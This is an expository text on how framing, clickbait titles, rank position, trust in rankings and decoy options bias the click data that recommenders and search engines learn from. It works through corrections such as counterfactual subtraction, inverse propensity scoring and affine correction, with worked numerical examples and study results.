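A much larger trial, with 52,465 job seekers, found that wording hardly mattered. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) worked on it with the French public employment service and reported it in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*. They classified people as pessimists or optimists using a prediction of how far each person misjudged their chances of finding work. Some people received a suggestion to look at related occupations. Others, all pessimists, received encouragement to search harder and aim for better-paid jobs.

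Each recommendation came in three wordings. One gave direct advice, one described what similar job seekers do, and one warned that people can misjudge their prospects. The table shows how each wording changed behaviour compared with a control group that received no recommendation.

| Wording | Extra applications in two months (optimists, related occupations) | Extra hours of search a week (pessimists, encouragement) |
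|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Behaviour of peers | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Awareness of bias | 0.51 | 0.86 |

The control groups averaged 4.31 applications and 12.1 hours. The application figures cover people who had recently applied for jobs on the service's website, and the hours come from a follow-up survey. None of the differences between wordings was statistically significant, and Crépon and colleagues conclude that a recommendation's content matters much more than its presentation.

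One apparent exception is that the bias-awareness wording raised the lowest wage pessimists would accept by 3.4 percent, while the other two raised it by just over 1 percent. Crépon and colleagues treat this as a real difference elsewhere in the paper, but by their own test, differences at least this large would have a 20 percent probability if the wordings were equally effective.

The trial also had less power to compare wordings than you would expect from its size. Judging by the published standard errors, two wordings would have had to differ by more than 0.4 applications for the difference to be significant, and the average effect of the recommendation was only 0.46. So the trial is good evidence that no wording was several times more effective than the others, but one could have been 50% more effective without the difference being significant.

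This result is more consistent with the study of coffee and hotels than it first appears. In that study too, the two persuasive wordings did about equally well. The large gap was between them and a bare mention of the feature, whereas all three wordings for job seekers came with a recommendation to act.

The decisions were also very different. Applying for a job takes effort, and people made these applications over two months, long after the message had left the screen. They also knew a lot about their own occupation. Framing is probably weakest then and strongest when people choose quickly between similar options with the wording in front of them, as they usually do when clicking on a feed. The similar results for hotels and coffee count slightly against this explanation, since a hotel is a more important purchase, but nobody in that study had to pay for a room.

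### Crediting the item with the appeal of its packaging

Suppose the tendency to click an article is the sum of two numbers, one for the appeal of its content and one for the appeal of its title. An article that scores 3 for content and 1 for title gets as many clicks as one that scores 1 and 3. If each article always appears under the same title, we can learn only the total of 4 from the log, no matter how many clicks it contains. A test like Upworthy's helps separate the two numbers because it shows the same article under different titles.

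The basic recommender model has no separate term for the title, so it attributes the whole 4 to the article. This error also affects which other articles it recommends. If a misleading headline about UFOs gets a user to click, the recommender offers that user more UFO stories.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Clicks can be Cheating* that a model trained to predict clicks will learn to rely on whatever users see before clicking and to neglect the rest. Giving the model content features that described quality perfectly would not prevent this, because users cannot react to quality they have not yet seen.

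### Subtracting the title's own appeal

Wang and colleagues propose a correction that needs only click data for training. They divide an item's features into exposure features, which users see before clicking (such as the title, caption or cover picture), and content features, which users see afterwards. They then draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

In the graph of an ordinary recommender, an item's exposure features, such as its title, and its content features feed into a combined description of the item. That description and the user's features determine the score. Wang and colleagues add an arrow straight from the exposure features to the score, to represent how a title can attract clicks whatever the content is like. They aim to remove this direct effect and keep the title's effect through the item's description.

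To estimate the direct effect, the method works out how a user would respond to an item that had a title but no content. This is a counterfactual, because no such item exists. The calculation has four steps:

1. One model produces a score *Y* for the user and the item from all the features. A second model uses only the exposure features, and a standard function turns its output into a number *s* between 0 and 1.
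2. The predicted tendency to click is the product *Y* × *s*.
3. Training fits both this product and the exposure-only score to the recorded clicks.
4. For ranking, the method takes *c*, the user's average *Y* over all items, as the score of an item with unknown content. The title alone would then earn *c* × *s*, and the method subtracts this from the prediction.

The final score is therefore

*Y* × *s* − *c* × *s* = (*Y* − *c*) × *s*

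Here is an invented example for a user whose average *c* is 2:

| Item | *Y* | *s* | Click prediction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, catchy title | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| B, plain title | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| C, catchy title | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.90 |

An ordinary recommender would put A above B. The subtraction puts B above A, because an average item with A's title would also have received most of A's predicted clicks. But C still ranks above B purely because its title is catchier. An attractive title lowers an item's final score only when *Y* is below the user's average. For every other item, a better title still raises the score, so the subtraction only partly corrects for the effect of titles.

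Wang and colleagues tested the method on about 1.5 million clicks from TikTok and 1.4 million from Adressa, a Norwegian news dataset. They treated a click as satisfying if the TikTok user liked, saved or finished the video, or if the news reader stayed for more than 30 seconds. They hid some of the satisfying clicks and measured the share that each method placed in a user's top ten recommendations. All the methods used the same underlying recommender.

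| Method | TikTok | Adressa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all clicks | 3.57% | 9.75% |
| Training on content features only | 3.56% | 9.42% |
| Training on satisfying clicks only | 2.95% | 9.51% |
| Extra weight on items clicked and then skipped | 3.46% | 9.70% |
| Re-ranking by satisfying clicks per click | 3.83% | 10.07% |
| Counterfactual method | 3.93% | 10.45% |

The counterfactual method did best on both datasets, with relative gains of 10 and 7 percent over ordinary training. Discarding the title did not help, presumably because titles also describe the item. Wang and colleagues also tested giving items the exposure features of other items that had often disappointed people. These mismatched items generally fell further in the ranking under their method than under ordinary training.

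Most of the gain, however, came from training on the new graph. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that trained this way but ranked items by the unsubtracted prediction. On TikTok, the share of satisfying clicks in the top twenty rose from 6.35 to 6.65 percent with the new training, and to 6.83 percent with the subtraction added. On Adressa, it rose from 16.12 to 16.98 and then to 17.12 percent. Having a separate model for the title seems to help more than the subtraction, possibly because it leaves the main model freer to learn about everything else.

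The method can fail when a title is attractive because it is accurate. Suppose item A is a film of a famous cup final, with a title that names the match. Football fans click because they know from the title what they will get. If the model's audio and visual features describe the match poorly, A could end up with the same numbers as clickbait, and the method would demote it below B. The clicks don't distinguish the two cases. The causal graph also has no arrow from content to title, although an honest editor writes the title to describe the content.

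It is hard to say how much later work has improved on Wang and colleagues' formula. A survey, *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023), presents essentially the same correction for clickbait. Shu and colleagues instead use the article's abstract. Their system learns descriptions of titles and abstracts that are similar when the two belong to the same article and different when they don't. This provides some evidence of whether a title fits its content, which the formula doesn't measure directly.

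On news data from Microsoft, the system scored a clicked article above an unclicked one 68.89 percent of the time, compared with 67.96 percent for the best competing system. But Shu and colleagues counted every click as a success, including clicks on clickbait, and a system that resisted clickbait might well do worse on that test. They also did not compare their system with the counterfactual method, so the result does not show which better recommends articles that people are glad they opened.

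### Signals recorded after the click

A platform that records what happens after a click can rank items by completed views, which is simpler and needs no causal graph. Suppose it shows two videos 1,000 times each. The one with the misleading title gets 200 clicks and 50 people finish it, while the one with the plain title gets 100 clicks and 80 people finish it. Ranking by completed views puts the second video on top, even though the first got twice as many clicks. An accurate title doesn't hurt a video's ranking under this method, because the people it attracts tend to keep watching.

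Methods of this kind gave mixed results in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Training only on satisfying clicks did worse than training on all clicks, especially on TikTok, where it discarded about 60 percent of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of data. Re-ranking worked better because it trained on all the clicks and used the later signals only to reorder the top twenty. It achieved nearly three-quarters of the counterfactual method's gain on TikTok and almost half on Adressa. These figures may be somewhat too high, since re-ranking calculated the share of clicks that were satisfying from the whole dataset, including the test clicks.

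Wang and colleagues could not have shown that their click-only counterfactual method worked without using the later signals, because they needed those signals to decide which clicks were satisfying. A platform that already records viewing time has little reason to leave it out of training. The counterfactual method is more useful where such records are missing or very sparse, though it could also be combined with them.

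Signals recorded after the click, such as whether a user finishes a video, are also biased. A user may finish a ten-second video before deciding whether it was any good. If a dull title draws only 20 clicks and 18 of those users finish the video, ranking by total completed views puts it low, while ranking by completion rate puts it high. But that rate comes from only 20 people, all interested enough to click despite the title.

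Longer viewing also does not guarantee more substance. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) introduces a score for how deeply a short video presents information. Lists from 13 recommenders scored about the same as videos picked at random. This is a problem only if users want more depth than they are getting, and the score does not measure how much depth they want.

Asking people directly avoids some of these difficulties. In the user study in *What Would You Click?* (2026), participants picked the most appealing of several thumbnails for a video, watched the whole video and then rated how well the thumbnail matched it. This records their expectation and later judgement separately, but few users of a real service would keep doing it for long.

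All of these signals depend on the user noticing that something was wrong. They work for clickbait, but a shopper who buys the "75% lean" beef may enjoy it just as much as if the label had read "25% fat". The people who chose a coffee or hotel after reading a persuasive explanation were as satisfied as everyone else. When wording changes a choice without causing disappointment, a platform can measure the effect only by describing the same item differently to different people.

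## How rank order and trust in the ranking inflate clicks

A recommender may show the same article first to one reader and fifth to another, but the article usually keeps its title. This makes the effect of rank easier to measure than the effect of the title. Rank also affects the clicks that search engines learn from, and it was for search that researchers developed most of the methods for measuring this effect.

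### Seeing and wanting

In the examination model, the standard account of clicks on a ranked list, a user clicks an item only if the user both sees it and wants it. Whether users see it depends only on its rank *k*, and whether they want it has nothing to do with its rank. The chance of a click is therefore

P(click) = P(seen at rank *k*) × P(wanted)

Suppose half of users want a film. If everyone looks at rank 1 and 40 percent look at rank 5, the film gets clicks from 50 percent of users at rank 1 and 20 percent at rank 5. A recommender that ignores this gap, called position bias, would estimate that the film lost more than half its appeal when it moved down the list.

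The model is deliberately simple and leaves out, for example, any influence of neighbouring items. "Wanted" means only that a user who sees the item would choose to click it, so an item with a misleading title can be wanted in this sense. Correcting for rank does not correct for the effect of titles and pictures on clicks.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) reverses position bias by giving more weight to clicks at ranks that fewer people see. The propensity, written θₖ, is the probability that a user sees rank *k*. IPS counts each click at that rank as 1/θₖ clicks, and each display without a click as zero. (The earlier repair for missing ratings, in which one critic counted for five, was the same method.) Writing γ for P(wanted), the average count per display is

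P(click) × 1/θₖ = (θₖ × γ) / θₖ = γ

The propensity cancels out, so the method is unbiased. On average, it gives the share of users who want the item, whatever its rank. The film above gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 at rank 1 and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 at rank 5.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, point out that the proof needs three assumptions: the examination model is true, the analyst knows the propensities, and, as with missing ratings, no propensity is zero.

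### Estimating the propensities

Platforms record clicks but usually not where people look, and an ordinary click log may not be enough to infer this. Suppose film A always appears at rank 1 and 30 percent of users click on it, while film B always appears at rank 5 and 12 percent click on it. Two explanations fit this log exactly. Perhaps 30 percent of users want each film, and everyone looks at rank 1 but only 40 percent look at rank 5. Or perhaps everyone looks at both ranks, and 30 percent want A but only 12 percent want B.

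A third film that appears at both ranks would settle the question. If 50 percent of users click it at rank 1 and 20 percent click it at rank 5, then rank 5 gets 40 percent as many looks. IPS needs only this ratio, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

*Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews several ways of arranging such swaps. A platform can shuffle the top results at random, so that every rank gets the same mix of items and any difference in clicks comes from the rank. It can also swap only the first item with the one at rank *k*. Or it can swap neighbouring items and multiply the ratios. If rank 2 gets 80 percent as many looks as rank 1, and rank 3 gets 80 percent as many as rank 2, then rank 3 gets 64 percent as many as rank 1. Swapping neighbours probably bothers users least, since no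 item moves more than one place.

Some logs already contain enough variation in rank to measure its effect on clicks without deliberately swapping items. A platform that tests two ranking systems side by side will often show the same item at different ranks, and analysts can compare its click rates at each. This works only if the differences in rank are unrelated to what users want. If a film moves to the top on evenings when people are in the mood for it, the analyst will attribute to rank some clicks that were due to the mood. In the doctoral thesis *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Hager (2026) warns that much of the variation in rank in a large public search log probably has such hidden causes and is not due to chance.

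The third approach, expectation-maximisation (EM), estimates both propensities and what users want from an ordinary log. It starts from a guess, say that 40 percent of users look at rank 5 and half of them want the items there. Under this guess, 20 percent of users click. If a user doesn't click, there is a 25 percent chance that they saw the item and didn't want it (0.4 × 0.5 / 0.8) and a 75 percent chance that they never looked.

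If the actual click rate at rank 5 is 30 percent, the method estimates that everyone who clicked looked, as did a quarter of the other 70 percent. This raises the propensity from 0.40 to 0.475. The same reasoning raises the estimated share who want the items from 0.50 to 0.56, and the method repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. It still needs data from several ranks to divide the increase between the two estimates. Few items in a search log appear at several ranks for the same query, so Agarwal and colleagues used items' features to predict whether users want them, so that similar items could stand in for one another.

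None of these approaches is entirely satisfactory. *Generalized Position-Based Model* (Knyazev, Bellini and colleagues, 2026) still describes estimating position bias as a known challenge, because random swaps may make the service worse for users and methods without swaps are often not accurate enough.

### Why rarely seen ranks give unreliable estimates

IPS is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off when the propensity is small. A display at rank *k* contributes 1/θₖ with probability θₖγ and otherwise nothing. The average of its square is θₖγ × 1/θₖ² = γ/θₖ, so its variance is

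γ/θₖ − γ²

For the film that half of users want, 1,000 displays give the following chance errors:

| Share of users who look | Weight of a click | Typical error in the estimate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 points |
| 5% | 20 | 9.9 points |

At the lowest of these ranks, the film would need about 39,000 displays to match the precision of 1,000 displays at the top. It would get, on average, only 25 clicks in its first 1,000 displays, and five more or fewer clicks would change the estimate by 10 points.

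The usual remedies reduce this variance but add some bias. Clipping limits the weights. If an analyst treats every propensity below 0.1 as 0.1, the typical error in the last row halves, but the estimate also halves, to 25 percent. Knyazev and colleagues also describe self-normalised IPS, which divides by the sum of the weights. This adds a bias that disappears as the data grow. Doubly robust methods start from a model's predictions and use weighted clicks to correct their errors. They reduce the variance if the model is good, but may increase it if the model is poor.

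### Clicking because the ranking can be trusted

The examination model assumes that a high rank attracts more clicks only because more people look there. In an eye-tracking study by Thorsten Joachims and colleagues (2005), people clicked the higher of two results more often even when they had looked at both and the two were equally relevant on average. They seemed to trust the search engine to put the best results first. In Agarwal and colleagues' model of this *trust bias*, users sometimes click an item they don't want, and the chance that they do depends on its rank.

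The trust model was fitted by EM to one week of searches in Gmail and Google Drive from May 2018. Once users had looked at an item they wanted, they clicked it almost equally often at every rank. They were much more likely to click an unwanted item when it was near the top, especially in Google Drive. The trust model predicted the following week's clicks better than the examination model did, improving the log-likelihood (a measure of fit) by 3 to 5 percent.

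Nobody asked these users what they wanted, so the estimates of unwanted clicks come only from the model. Anything else that adds clicks at the top regardless of the item, such as a habit of opening the first result, would look the same as trust in the ranking. Such trust can be sensible, because a high place in a good ranking is evidence that an item is worth opening. But a recommender that learns from these clicks counts its own ranking twice, just as it counts its own predictions twice when it learns from anchored ratings.

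### Why IPS fails under trust bias

An invented example shows how trust bias defeats IPS. Everyone looks at rank 1. Users who see an item there click it with probability 0.9 if they want it and 0.5 if they don't. Only 40 percent look at rank 5, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Item A, which 30 percent of users want, is at rank 1, and item B, which 60 percent want, is at rank 5. The click rates are

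A: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.62

B: 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.232

IPS divides these by the true propensities, 1 and 0.4, which gives 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B. This removes most of the gap, but A still scores higher even though twice as many people want B.

To see what went wrong, let *m* be the probability that a user who sees a wanted item at rank *k* clicks it, and *n* the probability for an unwanted one. Then

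P(click) = θₖ × [*m*γ + *n*(1 − γ)] = αₖγ + βₖ

where αₖ = θₖ(*m* − *n*) and βₖ = θₖ*n*. Mathematicians call this an affine relation, meaning a multiplication followed by an addition. The added βₖ is the click rate that even an item nobody wants would get at that rank. It is 0.5 at rank 1 and 0.04 at rank 5.

IPS only multiplies clicks by a weight for each rank, and no single set of weights can correct for trust as well as for whether users look at an item. For a fair comparison, the weights would have to give two equally wanted items the same score at ranks 1 and 5. If nobody wants either item, the click rates are 0.5 at rank 1 and 0.04 at rank 5, so a click at rank 5 would have to count 12.5 times as much as one at rank 1. If everybody wants both, the rates are 0.9 and 0.36, and a click at rank 5 would have to count only 2.5 times as much. The analyst can't choose the weight to suit the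 item without already knowing how many people want it.

Vardasbi and colleagues prove in general that fixed weights can work only if trust raises clicks on wanted and unwanted items by the same factor. Here, moving an item from rank 5 to rank 1 doesn't change the probability of a click if the item is wanted, but multiplies it by five if the item is unwanted.

The proof also covers the correction that Agarwal and colleagues had proposed, which multiplies the usual IPS weight by *m*/(*m* + *n*). If half of all items are wanted, this factor is the probability that a user who clicked really wanted the item. In the example, the correction gives A a score of 0.40 and B a score of 0.52, which is the right order. But it would give 0.32 to an item at rank 1 that nobody wants and only 0.23 to an item at rank 5 that 20 percent of users want.

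### Subtracting the clicks that trust adds

Because the relation is affine, undoing it takes a subtraction and then a division. Vardasbi and colleagues replace each response with

(click − βₖ) / αₖ

where "click" is 1 or 0. Its average is (αₖγ + βₖ − βₖ)/αₖ = γ, so the correction is unbiased under the trust model. The whole example then looks like this:

| | Item A, rank 1 | Item B, rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
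| Users who want it | 30% | 60% |
| Click rate | 0.62 | 0.232 |
| After IPS | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| αₖ and βₖ | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.32 and 0.04 |
| After the affine correction | 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.192 / 0.32 = 0.60 |

Unlike IPS, this method also learns from items that were shown but not clicked. At rank 1, a click counts as +1.25 and no click as −1.25, since even uninterested users click the top item half the time. At rank 5, a click counts as +3 and no click as only −0.125, because most users never look that far down. If *n* is zero at every rank, βₖ is also zero and the method becomes ordinary IPS, apart from a scaling factor.

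The subtraction makes the estimates less precise. After 100 displays of each item, the typical error in A's estimate is about 12 points, compared with 5 under IPS. With a small log, A and B could therefore easily end up in the wrong order, even if αₖ and βₖ are known exactly.

Vardasbi and colleagues tested the method on two public search datasets, from Yahoo and Microsoft, using simulated clicks. With more than a million clicks, it produced better rankings than IPS and the correction from Agarwal and colleagues in every setting tested. With few clicks, it did about the same or slightly worse. When position bias was mild, it came close to a ranker trained on the true relevance of each result. The simulation favoured the method because the simulated users followed exactly the click model that the method assumes.

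### Where the trust parameters come from

Operators of a real platform have to estimate αₖ and βₖ. In the simulations, estimating them by EM reduced accuracy only slightly, even though the estimates of αₖ were not very good. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that βₖ matters more. An error that multiplies every αₖ by the same factor rescales all the scores without reordering them, but an error in βₖ favours whichever items appeared at that rank.

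Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, show that such errors leave a bias that more data cannot remove. If an analyst assumed that users click unwanted items at rank 1 with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, item A's estimate would be 0.53, still just below B's. If the analyst assumed 0.1, A's estimate would be 0.65, above B's. Vardasbi and colleagues also describe the estimation as circular, because good estimates of αₖ and βₖ require good estimates of what users want, and vice versa.

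Their alternative uses the click rates of all items shown at the same rank. In the example, wanted items at rank 1 should have rates near 0.9 and unwanted ones near 0.5. The method fits two overlapping groups to the observed rates and calculates the probability that each item belongs to the upper group. In simulations it matched or beat the affine correction and trained far faster. It suits searches where each result is either relevant or not. Item A, with a rate of 0.62, belongs to neither group, and a recommender whose users have different tastes may have many such items.

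Random swaps are less informative here than under the examination model. An item that 30 percent of users want would have a click rate of 0.62 at rank 1 and 0.136 at rank 5, a ratio of 0.22. For an item that 60 percent want, the rates would be 0.74 and 0.232, a ratio of 0.31. An analyst who took these ratios for propensities would conclude that 22 to 31 percent of users look at rank 5, when 40 percent do. A similar underestimate may have occurred in the Gmail data, where estimates of how many users look at the lower ranks were higher under the trust model than under the examination model.

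Swaps still allow a direct comparison without knowing αₖ or βₖ. If B moved to rank 1, its click rate would be 0.74, higher than A's 0.62. Items at the same rank get the same amount of attention and trust, so their click rates there put them in the right order.

### A live test in Gmail

Agarwal and colleagues also tested their correction on Gmail users, with about 100 million searches for each of three ranking systems. The first used IPS with propensities from random swaps, the second used IPS with propensities from EM, and the third added the trust correction. Compared with the first system, the second raised the share of searches that led to a click by 0.26 ± 0.40 percent, and the third raised it by 0.33 ± 0.28 percent.

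The improvement from the trust correction is therefore small and only just distinguishable from zero, and the data can't show that it beat the second system. Still, a click is a fairly good sign of success here, because people searching their own mail usually know which message they want. The same result would mean less in a feed, where people often aren't looking for anything in particular.

### The Baidu tests

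Academic researchers rarely have access to live users, and for years most tested these methods on simulated clicks. The Chinese search engine Baidu then released a log of 1.2 billion real search sessions, along with experts' relevance grades for the results of about 7,000 queries. In the first tests on this log, correcting for position made hardly any difference. Hager repeated the tests with six correction methods, better-tuned models and a cleaned sample of about 1.8 million sessions for training the smaller models.

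All four estimates of position bias, three from results that had appeared at several ranks and one from EM, showed attention falling steeply down the page. The corrections made the models better at predicting clicks but did not reliably improve the rankings according to the experts. The score in the table adds up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with less weight for lower places. "Result by result" training fits each click separately, and "whole list" training compares the results on a page with one another.

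| What Hager trained | No correction | IPS | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, result by result | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.66 |
| Small model, whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| Language model, result by result | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Language model, whole list | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

In the small models, the corrections changed the score by about 0.1 at most, while switching to whole-list training alone raised it by about 0.3. IPS substantially lowered the scores of both language models, and one scored below a random ordering, which gets 6.69. Hager trained each language model only once, so part of these larger differences may be due to chance.

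The experts may have been grading something other than what users wanted, so the tests do not show that the corrections failed to recover what users wanted. BM25, an old formula that rates how well the words in a document match the query, scored 9.54 without learning from clicks. Models that received the BM25 score as an input and trained on clicks did worse than BM25 alone, so what users clicked on evidently differed somewhat from what the experts rewarded.

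Hager considers several other explanations. The experts graded documents from the top 1,000 candidates, many of which were presumably much less relevant than the top ten that users saw. Only 13 percent of the graded queries appeared in the training log. Users may also behave in more complicated ways than the examination model allows. None of the six methods had a term for trust bias, so if Baidu's users often clicked the top result because they trusted the ranking, all six would have left those clicks in.

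A later chapter of the thesis gives some support to the idea that users are more complicated. Hager built neural versions of ten click models, several of which assume that users read down the page and may stop when they find something good. One also separates how appealing a result looks before the click from how satisfying it is afterwards. Judged by the experts' grades, some of these richer models ranked results better than a standard model of position bias. The models that predicted clicks best again did not rank results best.

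### When good items are always near the top

Many companies correct for rank with a two-tower model, in which one neural network scores the item from its features and another scores its rank. During training, the model predicts clicks from the sum of the two scores. Afterwards, the platform ranks items by the first score alone.

If every item has appeared at only one rank, this separation is arbitrary. Raising the scores of all the items at rank 5 by one point and lowering the score of rank 5 itself by one point leaves every prediction unchanged. A good recommender makes items more likely to stay at one rank, because it keeps putting the same strong items at the top. In earlier simulations, two-tower models had ranked items worse when their clicks came from a better system. That would be a problem for companies, since each improvement to their recommender would make the data less useful for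 training the next one.

Hager's analysis is more reassuring. Swaps only need to link the ranks in a chain, with some items appearing at ranks 1 and 2, others at 2 and 3, and so on, so a platform doesn't have to show every item at every rank. Similar items can also replace swaps. If two nearly identical comedies appear at ranks 1 and 5, a model that gives them nearly identical scores has to attribute the difference in their clicks to rank. Using similar items this way becomes harder as the model uses more features, because fewer items are then closely similar.

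If the ranks are linked in one of these ways and the model can describe how users behave, the quality of the old recommender doesn't affect the scores that training converges on. In simulations with a million sessions, models that met these conditions recovered the true effect of rank even when the old recommender was very good.

The model can misjudge the effect of rank when it lacks information that influenced the old ranking. For example, editors might always put award-winning films first, while the new model has no information about awards. Award winners get extra clicks because people want them, but the model can attribute those clicks only to rank 1. It then overestimates the effect of that rank and undervalues the other films that appear there. Hager found such errors when the two-tower model had only 100 of the old ranker's 136 features, and the errors grew as the old ranking became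 less random.

The alarming earlier result seems to have had the same cause. Those simulations sorted documents directly by the experts' grades, which the models could not fully predict from the features they had, so the old ranker was in effect using information that the new model lacked.

When the missing information is unavailable, Hager proposes weighting each record by one divided by the probability that the item appeared at that rank. In the simulations, this removed the extra error from uneven ranking but not the error from the missing features. The method also requires some randomness in the ranking, because if a film always appears at rank 1, weighting cannot be used to estimate what would have happened at rank 5.

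### How platforms measure items in 2026

A platform can know the probability of each display more easily than an outside researcher can, because its own software makes the choice. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a measurement framework at Netflix that uses these probabilities. Part of the recommender explores by choosing among items at random and recording the probability of each choice. IPS with these probabilities corrects for how often the recommender chose an item, so it does not depend on estimates of where people look.

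Guo and colleagues account for rank by comparing each item with others at the same position, then combining the differences across positions. They include no term for trust bias, but the comparison removes much of it. Under the trust model, the difference in click rate between two items at rank *k* is αₖ times the difference in how many users want them, because βₖ cancels out. But αₖ still varies with rank, so a two-point lead at rank 1 may not reflect the same difference in demand as a two-point lead at rank 5.

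Knyazev and colleagues address a related trade-off in predicting how many clicks a new ranking would get. An analyst who uses only old clicks on the same item at the same rank doesn't need to estimate position bias, but has few clicks to work with. Adjusting clicks from other ranks for position bias provides more data, but brings in any error in the estimate of that bias. Their method learns how much to rely on each rank, giving less weight to ranks where an error would do most harm. It predicted clicks more accurately than existing methods across a wide range of errors, but the analyst has to supply a rough limit on how large those errors could be.

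Netflix also estimates what it would lose by removing an item. If 10 percent of users click a film, and 9 percent would click whatever replaced it, the film adds only one percentage point. The estimate therefore excludes clicks that any item in that place would have received. To check the estimates, Guo and colleagues used 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows of titles from its home page and measured the lost engagement. The estimates accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the measured effects.

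That strongly supports using the method to predict engagement without running an experiment each time. But the experiments also measured engagement, so they can't show whether people valued what they watched. A row that drew users into programmes they later regretted would look valuable in both the estimate and the experiment.

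## How the other options on the screen change the choice

Corrections for rank usually treat each item on a page separately. The examination model, for example, assumes that a user who sees a film either wants it or doesn't, whatever appears next to it. But people often pick one option from several, such as a hotel for Friday night, so an item's clicks also depend on its rivals. Some of this is ordinary competition. A good hotel loses bookings when a better one appears beside it, though nobody thinks less of it. In other cases, which psychologists call context effects, a third option changes which of two others people prefer.

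### Decoys, compromises and contrasts

*Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) illustrates the best-known context effect, the attraction effect, with subscription plans. A fan can support an artist for 300 yen a month, or pay 500 yen and get a better reward. The artist then adds a 1,000-yen plan with the same reward as the 500-yen plan. The new plan is plainly worse than the 500-yen plan, but it leads more fans to choose the 500-yen plan over the 300-yen one. The added plan is called the decoy, the 500-yen plan is the target and the 300-yen plan is the competitor.

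The compromise effect is people's tendency to favour the middle option. In an example from *Consumer Decision Making and Configuration Systems*, one internet plan has a download limit of 5 GB and costs 15 a month, and another has a limit of 10 GB and costs 30. Adding a 12 GB plan for 50 makes the 10 GB plan more attractive, because it now offers only slightly less than the top plan for much less money. The 12 GB plan is still a reasonable choice for people who need the extra 2 GB.

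The contrast effect depends on the rate at which buyers trade one attribute for another. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, explain it with three cars. The first gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, the second gets 35 and costs $35,000, and the third gets 36 and costs $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first and second cars but $7,000 between the second and third, so the third car makes the second look like a bargain. In the internet plans, an extra gigabyte likewise costs 3 at the first step and 10 at the second, so a single experiment may not show which of the two effects produced the result.

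Responding to the third car can be reasonable, since a buyer who doesn't know what fuel economy normally costs can learn something from it. But a recommender that records only the purchase will treat the second car as more appealing, even though that added appeal may disappear when the third car isn't shown.

### The logit model and its independence assumption

To learn from choices among several options, a recommender needs a model of how people choose. The standard one, the multinomial logit model, gives every item a score *u*. The probability that a user picks A from the options on the screen is

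P(A) = e^*u*(A) / (the sum of e^*u* over all the options shown)

With only two options, this is the formula that BPR uses for pairs. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B gives

P(A) / P(B) = e^(*u*(A) − *u*(B))

No other item appears in this ratio. If users pick A twice as often as B when they see only those two, they should still pick A twice as often when they see ten more options. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

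The logit model handles ordinary competition well. A hotel with a score of 0 gets 25 percent of the bookings when it appears beside three others that also score 0, but only 11 percent beside three that score 1. A recommender that measured appeal by bookings per display would rate the hotel less than half as appealing in the second case, but a logit model that accounts for the rivals' scores would still give it a 0.

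Decoys break the independence assumption. Here is an invented example in which users like A and B equally, and the decoy is worse than A in every respect:

| | A | B | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices without the decoy | 50% | 50% | – |
| Actual choices with the decoy | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| What a logit model trained on the second row predicts without the decoy | 63% | 37% | – |

The model learns from the second row that A's score exceeds B's by ln(60/35), or about 0.54. It applies that lead to screens without the decoy, so it ranks A above B even though users like the two equally. It could also rank A above an item that users like more. If 55 percent of users preferred B to A without a decoy, B's true lead would be 0.20, but a decoy of the same strength would put A ahead by 0.34.

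### Do decoys work with real products?

Most laboratory studies of decoys describe each option with two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. Frederick and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with between 68 and 681 participants, in which people could see or taste at least one attribute, or read about it in words. The products included jelly beans, popcorn and hotel rooms shown in photographs. The decoy did not significantly raise the target's share in any study, and it lowered that share about as often as it raised it. For example, 53 percent of people chose grape when they tasted cherry and grape drinks, but only 39 percent chose the full-strength grape drink when they could also taste a watered-down one.

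Frederick and colleagues then changed only how they presented the options. People chose between a safer gamble and a riskier one with a larger prize. The decoy was slightly worse than the risky gamble. Some people read the chance of winning as a percentage, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel.

| Gambles | How people saw the chance of winning | Chose the risky gamble, no decoy | Chose the risky gamble, with decoy |
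|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes of about $200 and $500 | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| Prizes of about $200 and $500 | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Prizes of $12 and $33 | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| Prizes of $12 and $33 | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |

One explanation is that people can compare rates of exchange, such as dollars per mile per gallon, only if both attributes are numbers. A larger replication by Yang and Lynn, summarised by Kato and colleagues, found a similar pattern across 91 choices. Attraction effects were significant in 24 percent of the choices described entirely in numbers, but in only 4 percent of those that used words or pictures.

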